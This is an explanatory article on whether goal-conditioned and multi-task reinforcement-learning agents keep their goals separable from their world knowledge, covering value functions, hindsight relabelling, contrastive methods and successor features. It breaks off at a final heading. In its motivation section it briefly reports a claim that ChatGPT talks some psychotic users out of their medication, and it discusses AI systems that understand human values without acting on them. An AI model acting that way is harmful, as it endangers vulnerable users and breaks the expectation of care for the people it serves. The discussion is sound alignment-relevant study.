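# Do Goal-Conditioned and Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Agents Have Separable Goals?

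## What it means for a goal to be a separate input

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. A standard agent has one reward function and learns to do one thing. Some agents, however, receive a goal along with their observations, such as a position to reach or a sentence to carry out, and pursue whichever goal they receive. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), traces the idea of using one agent for many goals to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. The field is now called goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. Such agents raise the question of how far an agent's knowledge of its environment can be separated from its goal, a question that is easy to miss when the agent has only one goal.

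### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The *state* is the robot's situation at a given moment, here the number of its cell. The robot has two *actions*, left and right. The *transition function* gives the next state for each state and action. Moving right from cell 3 leads to cell 4, while moving left from cell 1 leads into a wall, so the robot stays where it is. (In general the function gives probabilities, because actions can fail.) The *reward* is a number the robot receives after each action. It gets 1 for entering cell 5, which ends the episode, and 0 for anything else.

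The *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount*, a number γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight from cell 2 to cell 5 receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.81. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. The best policy here is to go right everywhere. A *value function* V(s) gives the return the robot can expect from state s if it follows a particular policy.

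*Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy's (2024) overview of the field, varies the discount factor γ on a similar grid of five states. At γ = 0, only the last step before the goal has any value. At γ = 1, every action has the same value, because the agent can always reach the goal eventually. At γ = 0.9, the values favour the shortest path.

Under the best policy, the value of a state obeys a rule known as Bellman's equation. For a corridor where actions never misfire it reads

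V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state that the action leads to. In cell 3, going right is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and going left is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the value of cell 3 is 0.9. R comes from the goal, s′ comes from the way the corridor works, and V mixes the two.

Now move the reward from cell 5 to cell 1.

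| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value when cell 5 is the goal | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | end |
| Value when cell 1 is the goal | end | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

The corridor works as before, but the best policy has reversed and nearly every value is different. Cell 3 has the value 0.9 in both rows, so that number alone does not show which end the robot is heading for. A robot that has learned only "go right" will keep bumping into the right-hand wall until it learns from the new rewards. A robot that has learned the transition function can work out the new policy before it takes a step, but only if it is told that the reward has moved.

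In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives no input that specifies its goal. As Colas and colleagues point out, it receives rewards for the transitions it makes but has no access to the reward function. The rewards change the policy during training, and the finished policy can then run without them. A *fixed-reward agent*, one trained on a single unchanging reward function with no goal input, therefore has no obvious part that we could identify as its goal.

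### Goals as inputs

A *goal input* is a signal, separate from the observation, that tells an agent what to achieve. A *goal-conditioned policy* chooses actions from both the current state and a goal input. It is usually written π(a | s, g), the probability of action a given state s and goal g. In the corridor, the policy chooses "right" in state 2 if the goal is 5 and "left" if the goal is 1. Murphy notes that such a policy is sometimes called a universal policy, and in the simplest version the reward is 1 when the state equals the goal and 0 otherwise.

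A goal needs more than a number or a vector, though. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact code for the goal together with a function that measures progress towards it. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of agents that work at several time scales, adds a third component, a continuation function that serves as the discount and sets the time scale for achieving the goal. For the corridor robot, these components would be the number 5, a reward of 1 for entering cell 5, and a discount of 0.9 that drops to zero on arrival.

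The goal code can take many forms. Besides target positions, Colas and colleagues list images, sentences, a choice from a fixed set of objectives, and sets of weights that balance several objectives. A signal is a goal input if it affects what the agent pursues, even if its designers don't call it a goal. For example, Agent57, a game-playing agent, selects at the start of each episode a parameter that balances the game's own reward against an internal bonus. Its developers presented this as a way of shaping the reward, but Colas and colleagues treat the parameter as a goal code in their survey.

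The code also means nothing until the agent has learned to interpret it. An untrained robot doesn't connect "5" with the right-hand end of the corridor, so it has to learn this in training. With a sentence such as "open the yellow door", the agent needs to know what doors are and what yellow looks like, among other things, before the goal can guide its behavior. So even a clean goal input provides less separation than it may seem to, because the agent's understanding of the sentence is part of its knowledge, even though the sentence itself is not.

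*Multi-goal* agents face a single environment with several reward functions. In *multi-task* learning, as both Murphy and Colas and colleagues use the term, the environment's dynamics can change as well. A multi-task agent may therefore fail on a new task only because it doesn't know the new environment, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it can take on a new goal.

A *world model*, the knowledge side of the division, is anything from which one can predict the results of actions in the environment. It may be a separate network trained for prediction, or information implicit in a policy. Zhu (2026) also uses the term broadly, remarking in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that even action policies can count as implicitly containing a model of the world. Zhu includes the task g among the policy's inputs but usually leaves it out of the dynamics, assuming that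 once the action is fixed, what happens next does not depend on the task. The corridor satisfies this assumption because a step to the right lands the robot in the same cell whatever it was trying to do. This property of the environment makes it possible for an agent to keep its knowledge separate from its goal, but does not establish that any given agent does so.

### Why the question matters

Writers on AI risk often argue that a system could know what people value and still not act on it. *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes between understanding a moral precept and being motivated to act on it. One of its examples is ChatGPT, which seems to understand that psychotic people should take their medication but, according to the page, still talks some of them out of taking it. The claim is easiest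 to state for a system that has a world model containing facts about human values and a separate goal directed at something else, but it does not strictly require this separation. The page also mentions human sociopaths, whom no amount of ethics lectures will move, and that example doesn't show whether brains store goals separately. Still, if knowledge and goals develop together in training, an agent might learn only the knowledge that its trained behaviour needed, in a form that serves only that behaviour. It would then be much less clear what "knows but does not care" means. This is why people disagree over whether training tends to produce a "goal slot", whose contents determine what the rest of the system works towards, or a search process that could be aimed at a new target. AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues against expecting such a slot.

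### Four tests

"Separable" can mean several things, and an agent may be separable in one sense and not in another. Four tests keep them apart.

*Sharing* means that the agent uses the same knowledge for different goals. Sharing data is not enough. Horde, an architecture from 2011, learns one value function per goal and updates all of them from the same experience, so experience gathered while pursuing one goal also helps the agent learn the others. But each function still has to be corrected separately. Under full sharing, if the robot learned that cell 3 had a slippery floor, a single correction would improve its route to every goal.

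*Swapping* tests whether the agent behaves competently when the experimenter changes its goal without retraining it. The robot has to reach the new cell by a sensible route, not just change its behaviour. Because an agent could succeed on training goals through recall, experimenters keep some goals out of training and test the agent on those. Colas and colleagues recommend this as a measure of generalisation, but warn that it is biased towards goals the experimenter finds relevant.

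In 1981 Adams and Dickinson ran a version of the swapping test on rats. They trained the rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and injected some of them with a drug that causes nausea. When the lever came back, disconnected from the dispenser, the injected rats immediately pressed it less than the others, although pressing it had never been followed by sickness. They seemed to combine old knowledge (the lever brings pellets) with a new valuation (pellets are bad). A year later Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500, and found that making the pellets unappealing had little effect on pressing in the second group. Longer training on the same task had turned flexible behaviour into habit. Whether a learner's goal is separable may thus depend on how much training it has had as well as on how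 it is built.

*Location* concerns whether the goal sits in an identifiable place. A goal-conditioned agent receives its goal at a known input, but a neural network may blend goal and state in its first layer, after which no group of internal signals represents the goal alone. A fixed-reward agent has no known goal input, so researchers have to look for the goal by examining internal activity and, better, by altering that activity to see whether the agent heads somewhere else.

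*Origin* is whether designers built the separation or training produced it. When designers add a goal input and vary the goal throughout training, training pushes the agent to use that input, because ignoring it lowers reward. If such an agent succeeds, it shows that separating knowledge from the goal is possible and useful. This is weak evidence about an agent trained on only one goal, because nothing in that agent's training rewarded keeping the two apart.

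### Two robots with the same behaviour

Agents that take a goal as input can have quite different internal structures. Colas and colleagues observe that a collection of separate policies, one per goal, also fits the definition of a goal-conditioned policy, because a "meta-policy" takes the goal as input and retrieves the matching policy.

Two corridor robots might both accept a cell number as their goal but store different things. The lookup robot stores five policies, one for each goal, and each policy lists an action for the other four cells, for a total of 20 entries. The planning robot stores the transition function, which has ten entries (five cells, two actions), and a search procedure that tries sequences of moves in this table until it finds the shortest one that ends at the goal. The two robots make the same moves for every starting cell and goal. Someone who could only set the goal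 and watch would see no difference, except perhaps that the planning robot took longer to compute its moves.

Suppose an engineer cuts a hatch in the left-hand wall, so that going left from cell 1 drops the robot into cell 5. Once the planning robot updates one entry, all its routes are correct again. The lookup robot has three outdated entries in two policies: the moves from cells 1 and 2 in the policy for cell 5, and the move from cell 1 in the policy for cell 4. Updating one policy doesn't update the other.

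An error in the stored information also affects the two robots differently. If the planning robot's entry for "right from cell 3" wrongly shows a wall, the robot can no longer get from the left-hand side of the original corridor to cell 4 or cell 5. A wrong entry in the lookup robot affects only one goal. This suggests that such agents could be told apart by changing one piece of stored information and counting how many goals the agent becomes worse at reaching.

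The two robots also differ on unfamiliar goals. The goal "be in cell 3 after exactly ten moves" requires no new facts about the corridor, so the planning robot can handle it if its search scores move sequences by the new criterion. The lookup robot has no policy stored for it. Zhu similarly describes planning with a learned model as searching for the sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. The goal appears only in the distance the agent minimises, and the model makes predictions the same way for any goal.

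In a corridor of n cells, the lookup robot needs n(n − 1) entries and the planning robot needs 2n. For 100 cells, that is 9,900 entries compared with 200. The lookup robot is faster, though, because it never has to search.

The lookup robot has a world model in the broad sense, because anyone who read all 20 of its entries could work out the order of the cells. A theorem about agents that reach many goals makes a related point precise. But the robot has no single store of that information that it uses for every goal. An agent can therefore contain plenty of information about its environment and still do poorly on the sharing test.

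Most real agents are neural networks, which don't have labelled tables. A network that takes s and g as inputs could work like either robot. It could also be a hybrid that recognises walls the same way for every goal but stores a memorised route for each of the few goals that were most common in training.

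## Value functions that take a goal as an input

The values in an ordinary value function V(s) all depend on one goal, so moving the reward in the corridor changed nearly all of them. An agent can instead keep a separate estimate for every pair of state and goal. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) does this with a method called DG-learning, short for "distance to goal". The agent keeps a table DG(s, a, g), its estimate of the number of steps needed to get from state s to goal g if it starts with action a and acts optimally from then on. In each state it takes the action with the lowest entry for its current goal.

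Kaelbling, in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, a companion paper, gives the rule for learning the table. When action a takes the agent from s to s′, the agent updates

DG(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) · DG(s, a, g) + α · [1 + min over actions a′ of DG(s′, a′, g)]

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The bracket adds the step just taken to the best estimate from the new state.

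The rule is valid for any g, whichever goal the agent was pursuing when it moved, so the agent can update its estimates for all goals after each step. If the corridor robot moves right from cell 3 while heading for cell 5, it can also record that cell 4 is one step away in that direction. Kaelbling reports that with this all-goals updating, DG-learning needed about a tenth as much data as Q-learning, the standard method, to cope with changing goals.

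Including the goal takes more memory, because the table needs an entry for every combination of state, action and goal. That comes to 50 entries for the five-cell corridor and 20,000 for one of 100 cells. The table also doesn't generalize between entries, so an estimate for cell 99 doesn't improve the estimate for cell 100.

### From a table to two vectors

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the table with a neural network. A universal value function approximator (UVFA) is a network V(s, g; θ), with weights θ, that approximates the value of state s under the best policy for any goal g in some set. The goals can be single states, regions, or vectors that describe arbitrary reward functions. A version that also takes an action as input, Q(s, a, g; θ), lets the agent compare actions directly. Schaul and colleagues expected one network to cover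 many goals because nearby goals give similar values, just as nearby states do.

The corridor shows this structure. Let V(s, g) be 0.9 to the power of the distance from s to g, so that a robot already at its goal has the value 1. (The earlier table started counting at the move into the goal, so its values were larger by a factor of 1/0.9.)

| State | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
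| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Each column is an ordinary value function for one goal. A UVFA has to reproduce the whole table. It can take the state and goal together as one long input, or it can process them in two streams. In the two-stream design, one network turns the state into a vector φ(s), another turns the goal into a vector ψ(g), and a simple function combines them. This is usually the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Each network receives only its own input, so this design looks like a promising place to find knowledge kept separate from goals.

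Vectors of length one are too short to reproduce the table. If each vector were a single number, the value function would be V(s, g) = φ(s)ψ(g). In the block for states 1 and 2 and goals 1 and 2, the product of the diagonal entries would then equal the product of the other two entries, because both would be φ(1)φ(2)ψ(1)ψ(2). But in the table, these products are 1 × 1 = 1 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the numbers were all positive, the function would also have to rank the states in the same order for every goal, whereas state 1 has a high value for goal 1 and a low value for goal 5.

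Matching the values exactly with dot products takes five numbers per state and five per goal, which saves nothing, but acting well takes fewer. We can assign the cells the angles 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°, and use the cosine and sine of each cell's angle as both its state vector and its goal vector. The dot product is then the cosine of the angle between the two cells, which is 1, 0.94, 0.77, 0.5 and 0.17 for distances of 0 to 4. These values are wrong, but they fall with every step away from the goal. Two numbers per cell are therefore enough for a robot to take the shortest route to any goal by always moving to the neighbouring cell with the highest value.

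Schaul and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid of four rooms. As they lengthened the vectors, the policy soon became optimal, while the values kept getting more accurate. With three numbers per vector, one number seemed to separate the insides of rooms from their corners, and the other two together identified the room.

### Training the vectors and testing new goals

The two-stream design can be trained in two stages. In the first, Schaul and colleagues put the known values in a table with a row for each observed state and a column for each observed goal. They then factor the table, which can have missing entries, by finding a short vector for each row and column so that the dot product of a row's vector and a column's vector approximates the entry they share. This stage doesn't use descriptions of the states or goals. In the second stage, they train one network to produce each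 row's vector from a description of the state, and another to produce each column's vector from a description of the goal. The goal network can then produce a vector for a goal that wasn't in the table. In slides on the work, they report that this method is 10 to 100 times faster than training the networks directly on the values.

Most of the tests took place in Lava World, a grid with deadly lava blocks and doors that teleport the agent to the next room. The score was policy quality, where 1 is optimal behaviour and 0 is random movement. In one test, Schaul and colleagues trained the network on a random half of the possible goals in a single 7-by-7 room and found that its values were useful for the other half. In another, with three rooms, the network needed about 1,000 further training samples to perform well on new goals, compared with about 100,000 for a network that started from scratch.

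A harder test used the four-room grid, with all the training goals in three rooms and the test goals in the fourth. Training included the fourth room's cells as states but never as goals. Because both streams shared their early layers, what the network learned about those cells as states could carry over to their use as goals. Policy quality was 24%, give or take 8 points, which is clearly better than random but far from competent. On the swapping test, then, this agent did well among familiar goals but poorly in a new region.

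The researchers supplied the correct values in these experiments, but they also tried learning values from reward in two ways. The first used Horde, which learns a separate value function for each goal, to fill in the table. In a three-room Lava World, a UVFA built from 12 of these functions predicted values for 25 unseen goals at least as accurately as for its training goals. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, they built a UVFA from the value functions for 29 pellets and compared its predictions for five other pellets with value functions that Horde had learned directly. The maps of predicted value look much alike, but Schaul and colleagues report no scores for play and say only that preliminary tests looked decent.

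The other way to train the network doesn't use Horde. It updates Q(s, a, g), for a randomly chosen goal, towards the reward plus the network's own discounted estimate for the next state. This could be unstable, so the paper replaced the dot product with the discount γ raised to the distance between the two vectors. With that function, the corridor needs only one number per cell, the cell's own position, and the fit is exact. The agent fell short of optimal play but generalised well if it had trained on at least about a quarter of the possible state-goal pairs.

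### Learning from the wrong goal

Hard-to-reach goals pose a further problem for learning from reward, because an agent that never succeeds gets no useful signal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a string of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has to turn a random string into a random target. It receives −1 at every step until it succeeds. With 40 bits there are over a trillion strings, so an agent acting at random will practically never hit the target.

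Their solution is to treat a failure as a success at something else:

1. The agent receives a goal and acts until the episode ends.
2. It stores every transition along with that goal and the reward.
3. It picks one or more other goals that it did reach, such as the final state of the episode.
4. It stores the same transitions again with each new goal, and recalculates the rewards to match.
5. It trains on a random mixture of everything in storage.

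Suppose the corridor robot is in cell 3 and has to reach cell 5, but moves left twice to cell 1. Neither move earns a reward. If the goal is then changed to cell 1 and the rewards are recalculated, the second move earns a reward of 1, and the robot has an example of how to get there.

This works because the goal affects the agent's actions but not the environment's dynamics, as Andrychowicz and colleagues note. The method also needs a reward that the agent can recalculate for any goal, and a learning algorithm that can learn from actions chosen for a different goal.

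A standard algorithm solved the bit-flipping problem with up to 13 bits, and with up to 50 when hindsight replay was added. In simulation, a robot arm had to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up a box and place it. The underlying algorithm solved none of these three tasks without hindsight replay and nearly mastered all of them with it. Hindsight replay worked best when the substitute goals were states that the agent reached later in the same episode.

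Andrychowicz and colleagues also studied agents that needed to reach only one goal. These agents learned faster when their training episodes had many different goals, as one would expect if the network reuses some of what it learns from other goals. But the agents still had a goal input, so the result is weak evidence about agents with a fixed reward.

### Learning without rewards

Contrastive reinforcement learning, a later method, learns entirely from this relabelling. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains one network to turn a state and an action into a vector φ(s, a), and another to turn a goal state into a vector ψ(g). Each training example pairs a state and action with a goal. In a positive pair, the goal is a state the agent reached later after taking action a in state s, with shorter delays more likely than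 longer ones, while in a negative pair it is a state picked at random from past experience. Training raises the dot product of the two vectors for positive pairs and lowers it for negative ones, so the networks learn to distinguish states that followed the action from random states.

With perfect training, the dot product equals

φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

where p(g | s, a) is the probability of drawing g from the states that follow this state and action, and p(g) is the probability of drawing it from all recorded states. Suppose cell 5 makes up 20% of the recorded states, but 40% of the draws that follow "right from cell 3" and 10% of those that follow "left from cell 3". The two scores are log 2 = 0.69 and log 0.5 = −0.69, so a robot that has to reach cell 5 should go right. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that p(g | s, a) is itself a value function, for a reward equal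 to the chance of arriving at the goal on the next step (times a constant). Since p(g) is the same for every action, the agent can ignore it when choosing.

The method did well on navigation and robot-arm tasks. It was the only one tested that solved the hardest of the tasks with direct state readings, moving an object from one bin to another. It also beat all the alternatives in five of six standard mazes where agents learn from a fixed dataset. Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, increased the depth of the method's networks from the usual two to five layers to as many as 1,024. Performance improved 2- to 50-fold, and new kinds of behaviour appeared. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that other goal-conditioned methods had not gained consistently from depth, and presents a competing method, also based on classification, that does especially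 well in mazes with a four-legged robot.

Two details limit what we can learn about the agent from the split between φ and ψ. First, the value function keeps state and goal apart until the final dot product, but the policy is a separate network that takes both as input and can mix them from its first layer. Second, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out, the probabilities describe where the agent has tended to go, averaged over all the goals it was pursuing at the time. So φ(s, a) reflects the agent's past behaviour as well as the environment, and changing the mix of training goals could change it even if the environment stayed the same.

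### What the state vector can leave out

A factored value function shares more than the lookup robot's five separate policies do, because a correction to φ(3) changes the value of cell 3 for every goal. But this doesn't show that φ is the agent's knowledge of the world and ψ is its goal. Training only requires φ(s) to contain the information needed to compute values through the dot product with ψ, which may be only the distances from s to the various goals.

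V(s, g) contains no information about what each action does. Suppose someone swaps two wires in the corridor robot, so that the command "left" now moves it right and "right" moves it left. The distances haven't changed, so every entry in the table of V(s, g) is still correct, and so are the vectors. But a robot that used the table with its old model of what the commands do would go the wrong way every time.

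Putting the action into the function, as DG-learning and contrastive learning do, helps with this. If the function shows that cell 4 is one step away when the robot goes right from cell 3, that transition can be worked out. But the function still stores finished distances, each of which depends on many transitions. When the hatch from cell 1 to cell 5 is added, the planning robot has to change one entry. In the factored table of V(s, g), the hatch makes the state vectors for cells 1 and 2 wrong if the goal vectors stay as they are. In a corridor of 100 cells, a hatch from one end to the other would make 49 state vectors wrong, while the planning robot would still have only one entry to change.

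Chidambaram Adaikkappan, Rajeswar and colleagues (2026), in *MSPR*, make this point more generally. They distinguish three things that an agent's internal vectors might be used to predict: the next state, the reward still to come on the way to a goal, and the action that leads towards it. They argue that success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. Their method trains the vectors on all three and averaged 67% success over 12 tasks, about 20 points above a method based on distances. The two methods differ in several ways, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of predicting the next state.

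### How much the goal vector matters

In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) introduce the distance-based method in that comparison, which describes a goal by its distance from every state. In the corridor, goal 5 becomes the list (4, 3, 2, 1, 0) and goal 2 becomes (1, 0, 1, 2, 3). They prove that such a list contains enough information for an optimal policy and that it filters out irrelevant noise, so two different pictures of the same situation get the same list. For large environments, they approximate the list by training a factored value function, keeping its goal vector, and feeding that vector to a separate policy.

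They tested this on OGBench, a set of tasks where agents learn from a fixed dataset to reach goals. With one standard learning algorithm, success averaged 41% over 13 tasks, versus 34% for agents that received the goal in its original form.

Park and colleagues tried having the agent act directly on the factored value function, without a separate policy, and it did worse on five of six tasks. They suggest that a four-legged robot's position in a maze may be enough to estimate its distance from a goal, while walking there also requires its joint angles. This fits the idea that a state vector may hold only distances, but the one exception was also a maze with a four-legged robot, where acting directly raised success from 28% to 58%.

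Keeping the goal separate also hurt performance on two puzzles that the agent had to solve from images. Success fell to zero with every learned goal vector tested, compared with 22% and 65% for agents that received the original goal image. Those agents stacked the current image and the goal image into a single input. When Park and colleagues made them process the two images separately, the agents also scored zero. Combining state and goal early seems to matter for a puzzle where the agent has to compare two boards light by light.

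In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether better goal vectors lead to better behaviour. They used simulated mazes, where they could calculate exact distances, and replaced the learned goal vectors with those distances while keeping everything else the same. Six of nine comparisons showed no statistically detectable difference. Exact distances did better in two and worse in one. They then gradually corrupted the exact distances until distant goals ranked in nearly the reverse of their true order, and again found no detectable effect.

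Finally, they gave each maze cell a goal code made of random numbers. In a large maze with a four-legged robot, success was 32% with random codes, 30% with exact distances and 32% with learned vectors. A random code carries no information about where the goal is, so the networks that take it as input must have learned which cell each code names. This presumably works only for codes the agent met in training, since a new random code would give it no information.

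Sakib and colleagues more than doubled success by adding the same kind of random code to the agent's observation of its own state. A simpler addition, sines and cosines of the robot's coordinates, raised success from 32% to 84%. The agents apparently had more trouble telling their current positions apart than telling their goals apart. Learned goal vectors still added about 13 points once the agent had the extra position features. These results all come from mazes, and the position features did not help in tasks where a robot arm handles objects.

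In *DAGR* (July 2026), Lei, Yang and colleagues question whether the goal should be encoded separately from the current state. If a robot arm has to move two cubes and one is already in place, only the other needs attention. A goal vector computed without the current state is the same whether or not the first cube is in place, so the policy has to work out what is left to do. Their module adjusts the goal vector according to the current state. The table gives success rates in per cent on some OGBench tasks for the original goal, Park and colleagues' dual vectors, and Lei and colleagues' adjusted vectors.

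| Task | Original goal | Dual vector | Adjusted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 16 | 28 | 82 |
| Humanoid robot, large maze | 3 | 3 | 62 |
| Simple point, large maze | 52 | 46 | 41 |
| Four-legged robot with a ball | 47 | 31 | 58 |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 35 | 60 | 35 |
| Average over 13 tasks | 34 | 41 | 55 |

The gains in the mazes are very large, but performance fell by 25 points on the two-cube task, which seems well suited to the argument. Lei and colleagues trace part of that loss to a normalisation step that erases the length of the goal vector. Removing or moving the step recovered about 8 points. They also found that the part of the module designed to pick out differences between state and goal contributed almost nothing in the large maze. The gain there came mainly from the gated connection that blends state information into the goal vector.

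The remaining, less interesting explanation for the maze results is that the module gives the policy a second, better view of the robot's own position. Sakib and colleagues found some evidence for this when they combined state and goal through a similar attention mechanism. It gained 23 points in the same large maze, but only 9 when the agent already had a clear code for its own position, too few to distinguish from chance.

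## Successor features: changing the reward by changing a vector

So far the goals have mostly been states to reach, but many goals are trade-offs, such as delivering parcels quickly without using much power. The goal input then has to describe a whole reward function, most simply with a list of weights.

Suppose a robot moves around a building where it can pick up coins and batteries. At each step, a feature vector φ records how many of each it has just picked up. A weight vector w sets what a coin and a battery are worth, and the reward is the dot product φ·w. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, use this form of reward to split the value function in two. The return is

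φ₀·w + γφ₁·w + γ²φ₂·w + … = (φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …)·w

because w is the same at every step. The expected value of the bracket is a vector called the *successor features*, ψ. This gives

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w

where ψ(s, a) contains the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a particular policy. ψ depends on the environment, the policy and the discount, but not on w. An agent can learn it in the same way as an ordinary value function, with the features in place of the reward.

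Suppose the robot has learned two policies. From its current position, policy A has ψ = (3, 1), meaning three coins and one battery, and policy B has ψ = (1, 4).

| Weights (coin, battery) | Value of A | Value of B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | A |
| (0.2, 1) | 1.6 | 4.2 | B |
| (1, −1) | 2 | −3 | A |

The robot can calculate every value in the table without further experience, even in the last row, where batteries are to be avoided. In that row, though, A is only the better of the robot's two policies. A policy that collected 2.5 coins and no batteries would be worth 2.5 under those weights, but the robot has no ψ for it.

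### Combining stored policies

The robot could choose the best stored policy for the new weights and stick to it. *Generalised policy improvement* does better by choosing again at every step. In each state, the agent works out the value of each action under each stored policy and takes the action with the highest value:

π(s) = the action a that maximises [ max over stored policies i of ψᵢ(s, a)·w ]

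In the corridor, suppose the robot has stored the policies "always left" and "always right", and its two features record entering cell 1 and entering cell 5. A new task gives a reward of 1 for reaching either end, so w = (1, 1). From cell 2, stepping left has value 1 and stepping right has value at most 0.81. From cell 4, these values are reversed. The robot therefore heads for the nearer end, which neither stored policy does from every cell.

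Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy in every state, apart from an allowance for errors in the estimated values. They also bound how far it can fall short of the best possible policy. If the estimates are exact and each stored policy is optimal for its own weights, the shortfall is at most

2 · φ_max · d / (1 − γ)

where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector and d is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights that have a stored policy. With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1 and d = 0.1, the bound is 2, which is loose when a single reward is around 1. Still, it makes precise the idea that an agent should do well on a goal similar to one it has practised. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), extends the guarantees to rewards that the features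 can't express exactly.

In one experiment, an agent crossed four rooms to reach a goal and could pick up three classes of object on the way. The experimenters changed the values of the three classes every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks in total. The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of a method that reuses old policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning.

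In another experiment, a simulated two-joint arm had 12 possible targets and trained on four of them. Practice on one target improved the arm's performance on all the others, including the eight it never trained on. However, the features were the arm's distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had built the test goals into the features before training began. This makes the result a less clear success on the swapping test than it appears.

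### Learning the features as well

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) removes the need for hand-picked features by introducing *forward–backward representations* (FB), which an agent learns from experience without any reward. FB starts from the successor measure M(s, a, s′), the expected discounted number of visits to s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. If the corridor robot goes right from cell 3 and keeps going, it enters cell 4 immediately and cell 5 one step later, so its expected discounted visits to the five cells are (0, 0, 0, 1, 0.9). The dot product of this list with any list of rewards for the five cells gives the value of going right under those rewards. For example, a reward of 1 in cell 5 gives 0.9, as before.

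A full table of visits for every policy would be enormous, so FB approximates it with two learned vectors:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) × (how common s′ is in the training data)

The forward vector F summarises where the agent will go from s, and the backward vector B summarises how it can reach s′. The vector z is the goal input. In each state s, the agent takes the action a with the highest F(s, a, z)·z.

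Turning a reward function into z takes no training:

1. Sample states from the training data and find the reward in each.
2. Multiply each state's B vector by its reward.
3. Average the results to get z.

The vector for reaching a single state g is B(g). For a robot that should reach cell 5 but stay out of cell 2, the vector is B(5) − λB(2), where λ sets the size of the penalty.

If F and B are exact, the policy for z is optimal for any reward r that produces the vector z. The value of following that policy is F(s, a, z)·z, and the policy always takes the action that maximises this value, so the value satisfies Bellman's optimality equation. Training is difficult because F describes the policy's behaviour and the policy depends on F, so training has to find both together.

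This also makes the separation less complete than it looks. B takes only a state as input, but F also takes the goal vector z, and it predicts what will happen while the agent pursues z.

Touati and Ollivier tested FB in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm, and in Ms. Pac-Man with 148 screen positions as possible goals. With large enough vectors, FB agents reached goals about as often as agents trained specifically for goal-reaching. FB agents could also head for the nearer of two goals or avoid areas that the experimenters made off-limits after training. For these last two tasks, Touati and Ollivier report example routes but no success rates.

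### How close zero-shot agents come

*Zero-shot reinforcement learning* is the problem of acting well on a reward function that the agent receives only after training. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rules out both further training and planning once the agent receives the reward. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, note that this would be easy if practicality didn't matter, because one could list all possible rewards to some level of precision and learn a policy for each. The resulting agent would be like the lookup robot, but with a far longer list.

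They compared FB with ten ways of learning features for successor features, on 13 tasks in a maze and with simulated walking robots. The agents learned from fixed datasets without rewards. For comparison, the researchers trained a standard algorithm, TD3, separately on each task, using the same data with rewards added. FB averaged 81% of TD3's score, and the best of the ten alternatives reached 74%. Most of the others were unreliable.

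The choice of features matters a lot because a weighted sum of them can express only some rewards. If a maze agent's features are its coordinates x and y, every reward has the form ax + by. Such a reward can send the agent as far as possible in one direction, but can't make it stop in the middle. On a ring of cells, the sine and cosine of the agent's angle are enough for reaching any cell, much as they were in the corridor. Features that describe the state well may therefore be unsuitable for describing goals.

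Features trained to predict the next state were among the unreliable ones in 2022. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) traces poor results with such features to their becoming too similar. Adding a simple penalty that keeps them distinct makes them competitive with methods based on the successor measure. So features learned without goals can still be used to describe goals, provided that something keeps the features distinct.

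### A humanoid that takes rewards as prompts

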